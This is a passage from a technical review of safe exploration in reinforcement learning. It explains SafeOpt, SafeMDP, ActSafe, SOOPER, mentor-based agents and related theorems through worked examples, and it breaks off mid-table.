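Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits between 0.5 and 10 percent, each on 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit for all 20. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. But the program only filtered existing answers, so the experiment did not test exploration.

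In the second experiment, a program chose which data to learn from. It started with 48 records and picked ten more, one at a time, favouring those for which its predictions were most uncertain. The three data sets described a robot arm (8,192 records), the noise of aircraft wings (1,503) and medical spending (33,005). The researchers marked some records as forbidden, mostly unusual ones, which the program also tended to favour. With conformal control, the share of forbidden picks stayed within the limit of 20 percent while the program's predictions improved. In some cases the predictions were better than without control. However, the researchers had given the forbidden records noisier labels, which may explain part of this gain.

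The third experiment imitated protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, which were invalid if they contained certain pairs of neighbouring symbols. The model first trained on about 100,000 sequences from a simpler search, then spent 20 rounds proposing sequences and training on the scores. Without control, the share of invalid proposals soon rose above 80 percent. Conformal control limited this share, and with limits above 60 percent, the search did slightly better than without control.

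Prinster and colleagues suggest that the controlled search wasted fewer trials. If 80 of 100 proposals are invalid, only 20 provide information about what makes a good sequence, compared with 40 if 60 are invalid. An invalid sequence here wastes only one trial, but nobody would accept a 60 percent failure rate if failures injured people. The researchers also deliberately chose a training method known to produce many invalid sequences, so there was more waste to remove than usual.

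A smaller test in two dimensions gave a similar result with a stricter limit. Conformal control kept violations below 40 percent at all three settings of an existing search method, which exceeded that rate on its own, and rewards were about the same or better.

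## Expanding outwards from what is known to be safe

Prinster and colleagues' method can make an action more likely only if the safe policy already takes it sometimes. To go beyond that, an agent has to work out that an action it has never tried is safe, which it can do when similar actions have similar results. A doctor who knows that one treatment is safe can try a slightly different one and, if that goes well, change it slightly again.

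### SafeOpt on a dial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the best of a finite number of settings, but tries only settings that score at least a threshold h. It starts from a seed set of settings known to be safe, and relies on a limit L on how fast the score can change with distance. If l(x) is the lowest score that the data allow for a safe setting x, then another setting x′ is also safe when

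l(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose a doctor is adjusting a nerve stimulator with a dial numbered from 1 to 20. The muscle response must score at least 2, and the scores of neighbouring settings differ by at most 1. Each measurement is accurate to within 0.5, and the doctor knows that setting 1 is safe. A first trial there gives 4.8, so the true score is at least 4.3. Setting 3 is two notches away, so its score is at least 2.3, which makes it safe. Setting 4 could score as little as 1.3, so it stays off limits.

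SafeOpt now tries setting 3, because the range of possible scores is widest there. The result is 6.0, which adds settings 4, 5 and 6 to the safe set. A trial at setting 6 gives 3.8 and adds setting 7. The possible scores are now:

| Setting | Lowest | Highest | Could be the best? | Could enlarge the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 5.3 | no | no |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.3 | yes | no |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 | yes | no |
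| 4 | 4.5 | 6.3 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | no | yes |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.3 | no | yes |
| 7 | 2.3 | 5.3 | no | yes |

A setting could be the best if its highest possible score is at least 5.5, which is the least that setting 3 can score. It could enlarge the safe set if a result at the top of its range would prove setting 8 safe. Setting 1 meets neither condition, so SafeOpt skips it and tries whichever of the others has the widest range, which is setting 7. If the result is 4.6, settings 8 and 9 become safe to try, and setting 9 might score as much as 7.1.

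An ordinary optimistic algorithm, which picks the setting with the highest possible score, would have gone straight from setting 1 to setting 20, because nothing yet rules out a very high score there. Sui and colleagues also tested a cautious version, Safe-UCB, which picks the setting with the highest possible score within the safe set. In the example, Safe-UCB would never try setting 7, because that setting can score at most 5.3 and setting 3 is sure to score at least 5.5. It would therefore never establish that settings 8 and 9 are safe. In their tests on 100 randomly generated functions, Safe-UCB did worse than SafeOpt on average because it sometimes got stuck in this way.

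The example derives every range from the limit on slope. The real algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which gives each setting a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. The range is μ ± √β · σ, where β sets how cautious the agent is. The range narrows when the agent tries that setting or a similar one.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it can reach. The proof makes four assumptions:

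- The seed set contains at least one setting, and all its settings are safe.
- The score never changes faster than the known limit L.
- The measurement noise is bounded and averages zero.
- The function is smooth enough, by a measure that depends on the Gaussian process, to stay below a known bound B.

"Reach" is an important qualification. If setting 12 scores exactly 2.8, setting 13 could score 1.8, so no number of further trials at setting 12 can prove setting 13 safe, even if setting 13 really scores 2.5.

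The guarantee also requires very wide ranges. The theorem sets β to 2B + 300γ · ln³(t/δ), where t is the number of trials and γ measures how much those trials could reveal. The range extends √β standard deviations on either side of the prediction, which is more than 360 after 100 trials with δ at 0.05, even if γ is only 1. An agent that cautious would hardly ever leave its seed set, and researchers often use much narrower ranges.

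Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on recorded data, including 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cords of injured rats. They wanted to find electrode positions that produced strong muscle activity without trying any that produced too little, since bad positions are often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable positions, while the ordinary optimistic algorithm soon chose an unsafe one.

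### Safe places with no way back

A doctor adjusting a dial can switch to any safe setting at any time, but a robot has to travel from one state to the next. It may reach a state that is harmless in itself but that it cannot leave. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to skiing down into a valley that has no lift back up.

They therefore define a policy as safe at level δ if, when the experiment ends at a random moment, the robot can return to its starting point with probability at least δ. Safety in this sense is a property of a whole policy. In one of their examples, a safe and an unsafe policy take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards.

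The robot must also have a single return plan that works often enough across all the worlds it considers possible. Suppose it knows that only one of two paths leads home, but not which one. A way home certainly exists, but the robot has only an even chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Their algorithm instead applies a stricter condition that it can check efficiently, so it may reject some safe policies.

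Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined this requirement with SafeOpt. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state to the set it may visit only if the state passes three tests:

1. The measured safety of nearby states shows that this state is safe too.
2. The robot can reach it from the states it may already visit.
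3. From there, the robot can get back to those states by a route that is safe all the way.

The robot looks at the permitted states that could enlarge the set and takes the shortest safe path to the one whose safety is most uncertain. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach. The proof relies on SafeOpt's assumptions and two more: the robot knows exactly where each move would take it, and it can travel safely between any two of its starting states.

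In a simulation, SafeMDP guided a rover across a 120 by 70 metre area modelled on real Martian terrain, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. It explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area within 525 measurements. Without the third test, the rover soon got stuck in a place with no safe way to its next target. Without any limit on slope, it planned as if the terrain were flat and tried a dangerous slope at the edge of the crater. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move. When the rover applied all the tests but did not favour states that could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

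These runs do not test the theorem directly, because Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives a range of only 1.4 standard deviations on either side. They chose this value to aim for safety at each step separately, because the wider ranges needed to guarantee safety over the whole run would have slowed exploration.

Whether a machine can get back may also depend on chance. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) covers machines subject to random disturbances, such as drones in gusty wind. The method tries a control program only if the machine is likely to be in a safe state at every moment of the run, and likely to end in a state from which it can be reset. A chemical reactor, for example, may allow a reset only in the first few minutes, before the reaction becomes irreversible. The method needs at least one program known to be safe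 and to end where a reset is possible. It stops exploring once its predictions are accurate enough for every run it is allowed to make.

### ActSafe: optimistic plans within pessimistic limits

SafeOpt has to keep track of every setting, which is impractical for a policy with thousands of adjustable numbers. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by learning a model of the environment. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action, with a margin of error, and any model that stays within those margins counts as plausible. The designer sets a budget d for the expected total harm per episode, as in a constrained decision process.

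The algorithm works as follows:

1. The program works out each policy's expected harm under the worst plausible model. The policy is safe if this is at most d.
2. Among the safe policies, the program picks the one that should take the agent through the states and actions about which the model is most uncertain. To predict this, it uses whichever plausible model promises the most to learn.
3. The agent follows this policy for an episode, and the program updates the model. As the margins of error shrink, the worst cases become less bad and more policies count as safe.
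4. After a fixed number of episodes, the program starts choosing the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

The program therefore uses an optimistic estimate of what it could learn and a pessimistic estimate of harm. If a policy's expected harm lies between 2 and 8 and the budget is 5, the agent cannot use the policy yet. It can do so later if data from safer policies narrow the range to between 3 and 4.5.

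A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode. After enough episodes, the agent's policy comes within ε of the best one it can reach in a given number of expansions. The number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

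The proof assumes that rewards and harms are bounded and that the agent knows how to score them. The agent must start with at least one safe policy, and all its policies must respond continuously to the state. Neither the harm nor the next state may change too abruptly with the state and action, and random disturbances must follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. The environment must also be smooth enough for a Gaussian process to give margins of error that are correct with high probability.

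As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It caused no harm in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the model's best guess did cause harm, as did an algorithm that explored without limits. Because it was pessimistic, ActSafe ended with a lower reward on the pendulum than either alternative.

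For robots that navigate by camera, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. A network with random initial settings cannot predict danger, so the robots first collected data for 200,000 steps during which safety violations did not count. After this, ActSafe caused much less harm than the earlier methods, although one of those earned slightly more reward. These first steps made up less than 5 percent of the data, but on a real robot somebody would have to supervise them.

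The agent's search for information mattered most when rewards were rare. On three navigation tasks that gave no reward until the robot reached its goal, ActSafe clearly beat a version that pursued only the reward, and it exceeded the harm limit only once. On a similar task with a pole and cart, a version that explored at random was unsafe at first and still failed to learn a good enough model.

### SOOPER: a fallback that is always affordable

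ActSafe may collect almost no reward during its first stage, because it ignores reward while it explores. SOOPER, the method from Wendl and colleagues, explores and collects reward in a single stage. It switches to a cautious fallback policy before the harm so far plus a pessimistic forecast of further harm reaches the budget.

Before each action, the agent forecasts the worst-case harm of taking that action and then following the fallback. Suppose the budget is 5 units of harm and the agent has already caused 2. The next action, followed by the fallback, could cause 2.4 more, for a total of 4.4, so the agent takes the action, which causes 1 unit. The action it considers after that, followed by the fallback, could cause another 2.5, for a total of 5.5, so the agent switches to the fallback instead. The previous check had already allowed 1.4 units for the fallback, so the total stays at 4.4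 or less on average.

Calculating the worst case over all plausible models would take too long, so the program predicts the fallback's harm with its best model and adds a penalty wherever that model is uncertain. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough penalty, this estimate is never below the true worst case.

Between episodes, the program trains a new policy inside its model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 20 and a safe way of continuing would earn 50, the agent learns to continue. The program also adds a bonus for states and actions the model is uncertain about, which leads the agent to collect data that reduce worst-case estimates, so it can go further before the fallback takes over. Because dangerous actions in these simulations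 harm nobody, the program can train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Wendl and colleagues' safety guarantee for every training episode holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem limits the total regret over N episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the budget, to an amount proportional to

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ is the most that the data could reveal about the environment, and also grows with N. Regret per episode shrinks towards zero as long as Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which is the case for very smooth environments.

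The theorems share many of ActSafe's assumptions. They assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve, that rewards and harms are bounded and known, and that the margins of error are correct with high probability. The environment must be smooth, with known limits on its complexity and on how fast the next state, reward and harm can change. The fallback must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state it must cause no more expected harm than the best policy. The best policy must cause at least slightly less harm than the budget allows and keep some randomness in its actions. The agent must also return to a starting state after each episode. Wendl and colleagues show how to extend the argument to rewards and harms that the agent has to learn.

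SOOPER was tested in five simulated tasks. The fallback was trained in a version of the environment with slightly wrong physics, and the agent then learned in the correct one. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also stayed within the limit. It did equally well in a task with camera images, and in one where the fallback was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

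The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The fallback came from a simulator that did not fully match the car, and delays in steering and position measurements made control harder. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The car ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy, and average harm stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work on fast hardware, although five runs on one course are too few to show how often it would fail. The theorems do not strictly cover these experiments, because the implementation estimates uncertainty from disagreement between neural networks.

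### Where expansion ends

An agent that never tries to enlarge its safe set can miss the best policy even if it makes perfect use of the set it has. Suppose a delivery robot knows two safe routes, which take 20 and 25 minutes. A third route might take 10 minutes but could be too steep, and its first part runs along the 25-minute route. A robot that optimizes only for delivery time always takes the 20-minute route and never measures the slope. To learn whether the third route is safe, it has to take the 25-minute route at least once. ActSafe and SOOPER reward uncertainty to make an agent explore in this way.

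Even an agent that tries to expand will have to stop somewhere. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines where. It uses "feasible zone" for the combinations of state and action from which the agent can stay within its limits for ever, whatever the plausible models allow to happen next. A larger zone lets the agent collect more data, and more data rule out some of the dangers that kept the zone small. The algorithm alternates between these two steps:

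1. It finds the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. It collects data throughout that zone, then removes every prediction that conflicts with the data or would require the environment to change too abruptly.

When neither step changes anything, the zone and the model are in equilibrium and safe exploration is complete. Earlier work typically assumed some form of continuity, and this paper proves that expansion is impossible without it. All the data come from inside the zone, so they can rule out a danger outside only if nearby actions have similar results.

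The zone at equilibrium may be smaller than the zone that is really safe. In three small simulated tasks without random disturbances, the algorithm never violated a limit. It found all of the truly feasible zone for a simple moving object and 96 percent of it for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle. For a pendulum it found only 52 percent, perhaps partly because the program removes impossible predictions only approximately. The result can also depend on what the agent knows at the start. For the moving object, halving the radius of the region where the agent already knew the physics cut the share of the feasible zone it found from 100 percent to 0.4 percent. Setting the limit on abrupt change too high can have a similar effect.

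The agent also cannot reach a separate safe region if it would have to try unsafe settings on the way. Suppose settings 1 to 12 and 16 to 20 on the stimulator are safe, but 13 to 15 are not. An agent that starts in the lower range would have to try an unsafe setting to get evidence about setting 18 from its neighbours, even if 18 is the best setting. To explore the upper range, it needs someone to give it a safe starting point there. A few safe settings that score only just above the threshold can also stop the agent, because it cannot prove that the next setting is safe.

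### The robot stops at junction 7

The ten junctions are an extreme case, because the robot has no evidence about a door before opening it. Suppose again that the robot knows that only junction 7 is dangerous. It can then learn the first six safely, and it can end any attempt by standing still until somebody carries it back to the start.

At junction 7, the robot cannot tell which door leads onto the stairs, because the correct door at one junction gives no information about the next. For either door, the worst plausible result is a fall. SafeOpt cannot prove either door safe, because no door the robot has tried counts as similar. ActSafe rejects every policy that opens a door there, and SOOPER falls back on standing still. If the budget is smaller than the harm of one fall, all three methods make the robot stop in front of the doors.

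If the agent were not allowed to stand still, it could not set out. At junction 7 it would have to open one of the two doors, so junction 7 would be off limits. Any untried door at junction 6 might lead to junction 7, so junction 6 would be off limits too, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier junction, back to junction 1.

By stopping, the robot gives up the reward, so its regret grows by 1 with every attempt. This does not contradict Wendl and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that similar actions have similar results. That assumption fails here, because opening one of two identical doors can lead to the goal while opening the other destroys the robot. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that safe exploration usually requires beliefs that connect what an agent has observed with what it has not yet tried. A thermometer would be enough here if the designer also told the robot that the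 stairwell is colder than the corridor.

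## Asking for help or holding back when errors are permanent

The robot in front of two identical doors at junction 7 faces what Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. This is Leike's pair of worlds again: one untried action brings a reward of 1 at every later step, the other brings 0, and nothing tells them apart beforehand. No learner can guarantee success in both worlds, for these reasons:

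1. Heaven may follow from either action, and both possibilities fit everything the agent knows.
2. Since its evidence is the same in both worlds, the agent picks action 1 with the same probability p in both.
3. Over T steps, the wrong choice costs T − 1. Expected regret is therefore (1 − p)(T − 1) in the world where action 1 is right, and p(T − 1) in the other.
4. These two amounts add up to T − 1, so at least one of them is (T − 1)/2 or more.

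Giving the agent a third action, waiting, does not help if waiting earns and reveals nothing, because an agent that waits forever loses as much as one that goes to Hell.

Proving any guarantee requires dropping part of this set-up. Most theory assumes that errors are not permanent, either because the agent can be reset or because the environment is ergodic. Some theorists instead judge the agent only from its current state, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action there is better than any other. Another option is to give the agent prior knowledge, such as SafeOpt's seed set. The remaining option is to let it ask for help from a mentor, a person or system that shows the agent a suitable action when asked.

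### Why thorough explorers destroy themselves

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its policy eventually does about as well as possible from its current position. This standard is very forgiving, because earlier mistakes don't count against the agent. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, in the long run, such an agent almost surely either destroys itself or loses every opportunity to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no means of destroying itself can do very little else.

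The proof first shows that an agent must keep trying everything to be asymptotically optimal in every possible world. Suppose it steps off a roof five times and then never again. Another possible world matches the real one so far, but gives the highest reward forever after a sixth step. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it would never take the sixth step in the other world either, and would miss that reward. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries. If each try carries at least a 1 percent risk of destruction, the agent has at most a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 of them, and the chance keeps falling towards zero with more tries.

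The theorem assumes that the real world has no Heaven, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It does not establish when the destruction would happen, and it applies only to agents built to succeed in every computable world. People are not such agents. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried, even though he might have been missing something wonderful.

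An agent that weighs the probable benefit of each trial can also stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, one trial at the start raises the agent's expected reward per step from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a trial at step 100 fails, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and further trials are no longer worth the reward the agent would give up.

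Cohen, Catt and Hutter also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it starts with a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over falls to zero, and its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with traps that deducted 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over on 6.7 percent of steps and collected more reward than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, however, and it can still walk into a trap while pursuing reward if it has wrong beliefs about what is there.

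### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) deals with wrong beliefs by reversing optimism under uncertainty. The agent ranks possible worlds by how probable it believes they are and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among those worlds.

Suppose the agent gives four worlds probabilities of 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent, and β is 0.95. It keeps the first three. A familiar policy earns 0.5 in all of them, while a new policy earns 0.9 in the first two and 0 in the third. The new policy is better on average but has a lower worst case, so the agent stays with the familiar one. With β at 0.85, the agent would keep only the first two worlds and switch to the new policy.

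The agent decides whether to ask for help by sampling one plausible world and one plausible mentor policy from its beliefs. It asks if the mentor's reward in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case reward by a large enough margin, or if every option has a worst-case reward of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

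They also prove that the agent will probably never be the first to cause any event E that has not happened before. The probability is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true world. The number c compares this with its initial belief in a second world, which is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as E has not happened, no evidence can separate the two worlds, so the second keeps its share of belief relative to the first. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this second world into account. The worst case of causing E is then 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

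Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, so the result also covers disasters its designers never thought of. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.1, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be 0.999999. The agent's list of possible worlds must also include the true one, and the calculations are feasible only when the list is very simple.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a more recent agent with several mentors, which defers to one of them whenever the value it expects falls to a fixed low level. Measured from all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, it does about as well as the best mentor or better.

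### Delegating every doubtful action

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the regret of an agent that has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. The agent chooses its policy by Thompson sampling from these hypotheses. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so it can still enter a trap if it happens to drop the true one.

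The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in each state. It may otherwise be mediocre. An agent that always delegated would then be mediocre too, but Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance. An agent with discount factor γ effectively plans about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The regret of Kosoy's agent grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and its number of delegations grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). If H becomes 16 times as large, the bound on regret grows eightfold and the bound on delegations doubles.

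### Ask constantly or court disaster

A finite list of states and hypotheses is of little use to an agent that never sees exactly the same situation twice. Such an agent has to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, express this as

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. Advice about one state may therefore be slightly wrong in a nearby state, but not disastrously wrong.

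This similarity is not enough by itself. Suppose each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges to 0.00005 in the middle, which satisfies the formula with L = 1. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

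An agent that asks 100 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 99 percent of the sections, and on average half of its guesses are wrong. It takes about half a million wrong actions, each with an average 0.000025 risk of catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about four in a million, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that this happens to any agent whose questions become rarer over time, because the number of sections can always grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

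The example works because the mentor's policy can switch at every boundary. If the agent knows that the mentor switches only once, say from action 0 to action 1 at some unknown point, it can learn about many other states from each answer. The VC dimension measures how varied the possible policies are. It is the largest number of states for which the class of possible policies includes every way of assigning the two actions to those states. It is 1 for policies with one switch from action 0 to action 1, and in the example it grows without limit as sections are added. The agent can learn safely if the VC dimension is finite and the states are not too concentrated in a few places. It can also learn safely on any sequence of states if the class satisfies a stricter condition.

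Similarity is still necessary too, because if any departure from the mentor's action were immediately fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible in general even when the class is learnable.

### From few mistakes to high reward

The 2024 result was about avoiding catastrophe alone. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper adds reward, in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows his own path, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven pays for it at every later step. The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

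1. Learning from a few answers. A standard algorithm that sees the mentor's action at every step makes a number of mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of T. The agent instead asks at random, k times in T steps on average, and gives the algorithm only those answers. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by T/k.
2. Making each mistake small. Before following the algorithm, the agent looks for an earlier state within distance ε in which the mentor took the proposed action. If it finds none, it asks. Any mistake it still makes adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
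3. Turning safety into reward. Added risk can cost the agent at most the reward of all the remaining steps, so regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk.

Suppose one number describes the state, L is 1 and T is 10,000. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the agent asks k = 1,000 random questions and makes T/k = 10 mistakes. With ε at 0.01, the mistakes add 0.1 to the risk, so regret is about 1,000, a tenth of the maximum. The familiarity check adds only about 1/ε = 100 questions, enough to cover the range. With 160,000 steps, regret and questions both grow to about 8,000, so each falls from 10 to 5 percent of the number of steps.

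With n numbers describing the state, regret and questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Average regret and the rate of asking therefore shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and halving either bound takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps:

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Exponent of T | Extra steps needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 16 times as many |
| 2 | 5/6 | 64 times as many |
| 5 | 11/12 | 4,096 times as many |
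| 10 | 21/22 | 4,194,304 times as many |

If each input consists of ten numbers, a trillion steps reduce the factor T^(−1/22) only to 0.28. A robot's camera images contain thousands of numbers, so the bound is almost useless there unless something compresses the images first. Actual performance may be much better than the bound. Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 bound for infinite environments in which the agent can recover from every error has the same exponent, so permanent errors are not the main reason for the slow rate. Plaut and colleagues describe their own bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest starting with recorded data so that the agent does not have to ask for help across the whole input space.

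### Holding back without a mentor

An agent that has nobody to ask may still be able to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees an input x and either abstains, always earning 0 and learning nothing, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy does well on the most familiar input, which they place at the origin, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

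The first proof shows that caution is necessary. Suppose the distance of an input from the origin is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Every input is at a finite distance, but the average distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L · distance. An agent that always commits on the first round has a regret of at least L · distance − 1 in that round, so its expected regret is infinite however well it behaves afterwards.

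Caution has limits as well. Suppose every input lies at distance T, where T is also the number of rounds. In one world, committing always earns 1. In the other it earns 1 − L · distance, which is 1 − LT for these inputs. Both worlds fit what the agent knows about the origin, and they look the same until it commits. Let q be the probability that it ever takes that first step. If it never commits, it loses T in the good world. If it does, it loses at least LT − 1 in the bad one. When a coin toss decides which world is real, expected regret is at least

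q · (LT − 1)/2 + (1 − q) · T/2

Both terms grow in proportion to T, so no choice of q gives sublinear regret. If L is 1, the agent loses at least 499.5 on average over 1,000 rounds.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore experiments only near the origin. It trusts inputs within a distance of ln T and divides this region into small cubes. The agent commits in each cube until the data show that the average reward there is negative, then abstains in that cube for good. Outside the region it always abstains. Regret grows at most in proportion to

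T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where P is the probability that an input lies outside the trusted region. This is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the logarithms matter. An agent that always abstains never loses more than T. Leaving out constants, the first term falls below T only after about 24 million rounds when n is 1. When n is 10, the number of rounds has about 390 digits.

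The model also leaves out traps, which are situations the agent can't recover from. The agent may make bad mistakes inside the trusted region, and enough later reward can make up for any single loss, which isn't true for a robot that is destroyed and earns no later reward. Abstaining must also be safe, which it would not be for a car in the middle of a motorway.

### What can go wrong with a mentor

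Liaw and Plaut point out that having a human supervise every AI system may be impractical as the number of systems grows. Guarantees that a system will ask for help less often over time only partly address this, because when ten numbers describe the state, its questions may hardly become rarer in practice. However, Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be any policy known to be safe, including an older program that engineers trust but want to improve on.

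Mentors also make mistakes, and most of these guarantees only ensure results close to the mentor's own. Plaut and colleagues think that an application without a mentor who is nearly always safe may be better avoided. Cohen and Hutter caution against relying on a mentor who only watches and intervenes, because a surgeon, for example, may never perform a certain dangerous sequence of steps, yet fail to recognise the danger when a machine proposes it. An agent that asks what the surgeon would do can benefit from habits that the surgeon cannot explain. If the mentor can reliably recognise danger, however, a veto interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

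The agent also has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar, which is a harder problem. Failing to ask for help may lead to a catastrophe, which is far worse than losing a little time to a needless question. Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 millimetres, a program that compares only sizes will treat the two as nearly the same and not ask. Their agent needs exact distances to earlier cases, though not a full description of what makes cases similar, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem. The choice of detector can make a large difference. In one test case in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the worst detection score had an error 29 percent higher than the best. An engineer can lower ε to make the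 agent ask more often, but this does not help if the measurements leave out what makes two cases different.

### One question at junction 7

At the ten junctions, the robot can easily tell when to ask. Suppose again that it knows that only junction 7 is dangerous, and that a mentor knows the layout. The robot tries doors freely at the other nine junctions. When it first reaches junction 7, it asks the mentor, who shows it the right door, and it does not have to ask again. It reaches the goal after 5.5 attempts on average, the same as the directed robot when it happened to survive.

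If the robot did not know which junction was dangerous, it would have to ask at all ten and would reach the goal on its first attempt. In both cases, its risk of falling is the chance that the mentor is wrong about junction 7. A mentor who is wrong one time in twenty reduces that risk from 50 percent to 5 percent.

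## When random trial is good enough

In the worst case, an agent that explores at random needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Yet much of the success of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to represent policies or values, has come from agents that explore this way. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of play for the first 50 moves, with three possible actions per move. Two standard algorithms with random exploration found the best policy in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

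In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for what such tasks have in common. They collected 155 environments in which every action has a fixed result: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games, and 33 small grid mazes. They used a program to record what each action led to in every state an agent could reach, sometimes tens of millions of states. This let them calculate values that an agent normally has to estimate.

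### What random play reveals

Suppose an agent takes one action deliberately and then acts at random until the episode ends. Its average return is the value of that action under the random policy. Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether an agent that always took the action with the highest such value would already be playing perfectly. This was true in 104 of the 155 environments. They also trained PPO, the standard algorithm that did well in the entropy traps, for up to five million steps in each environment:

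| Is it best to act greedily on the random policy's values? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
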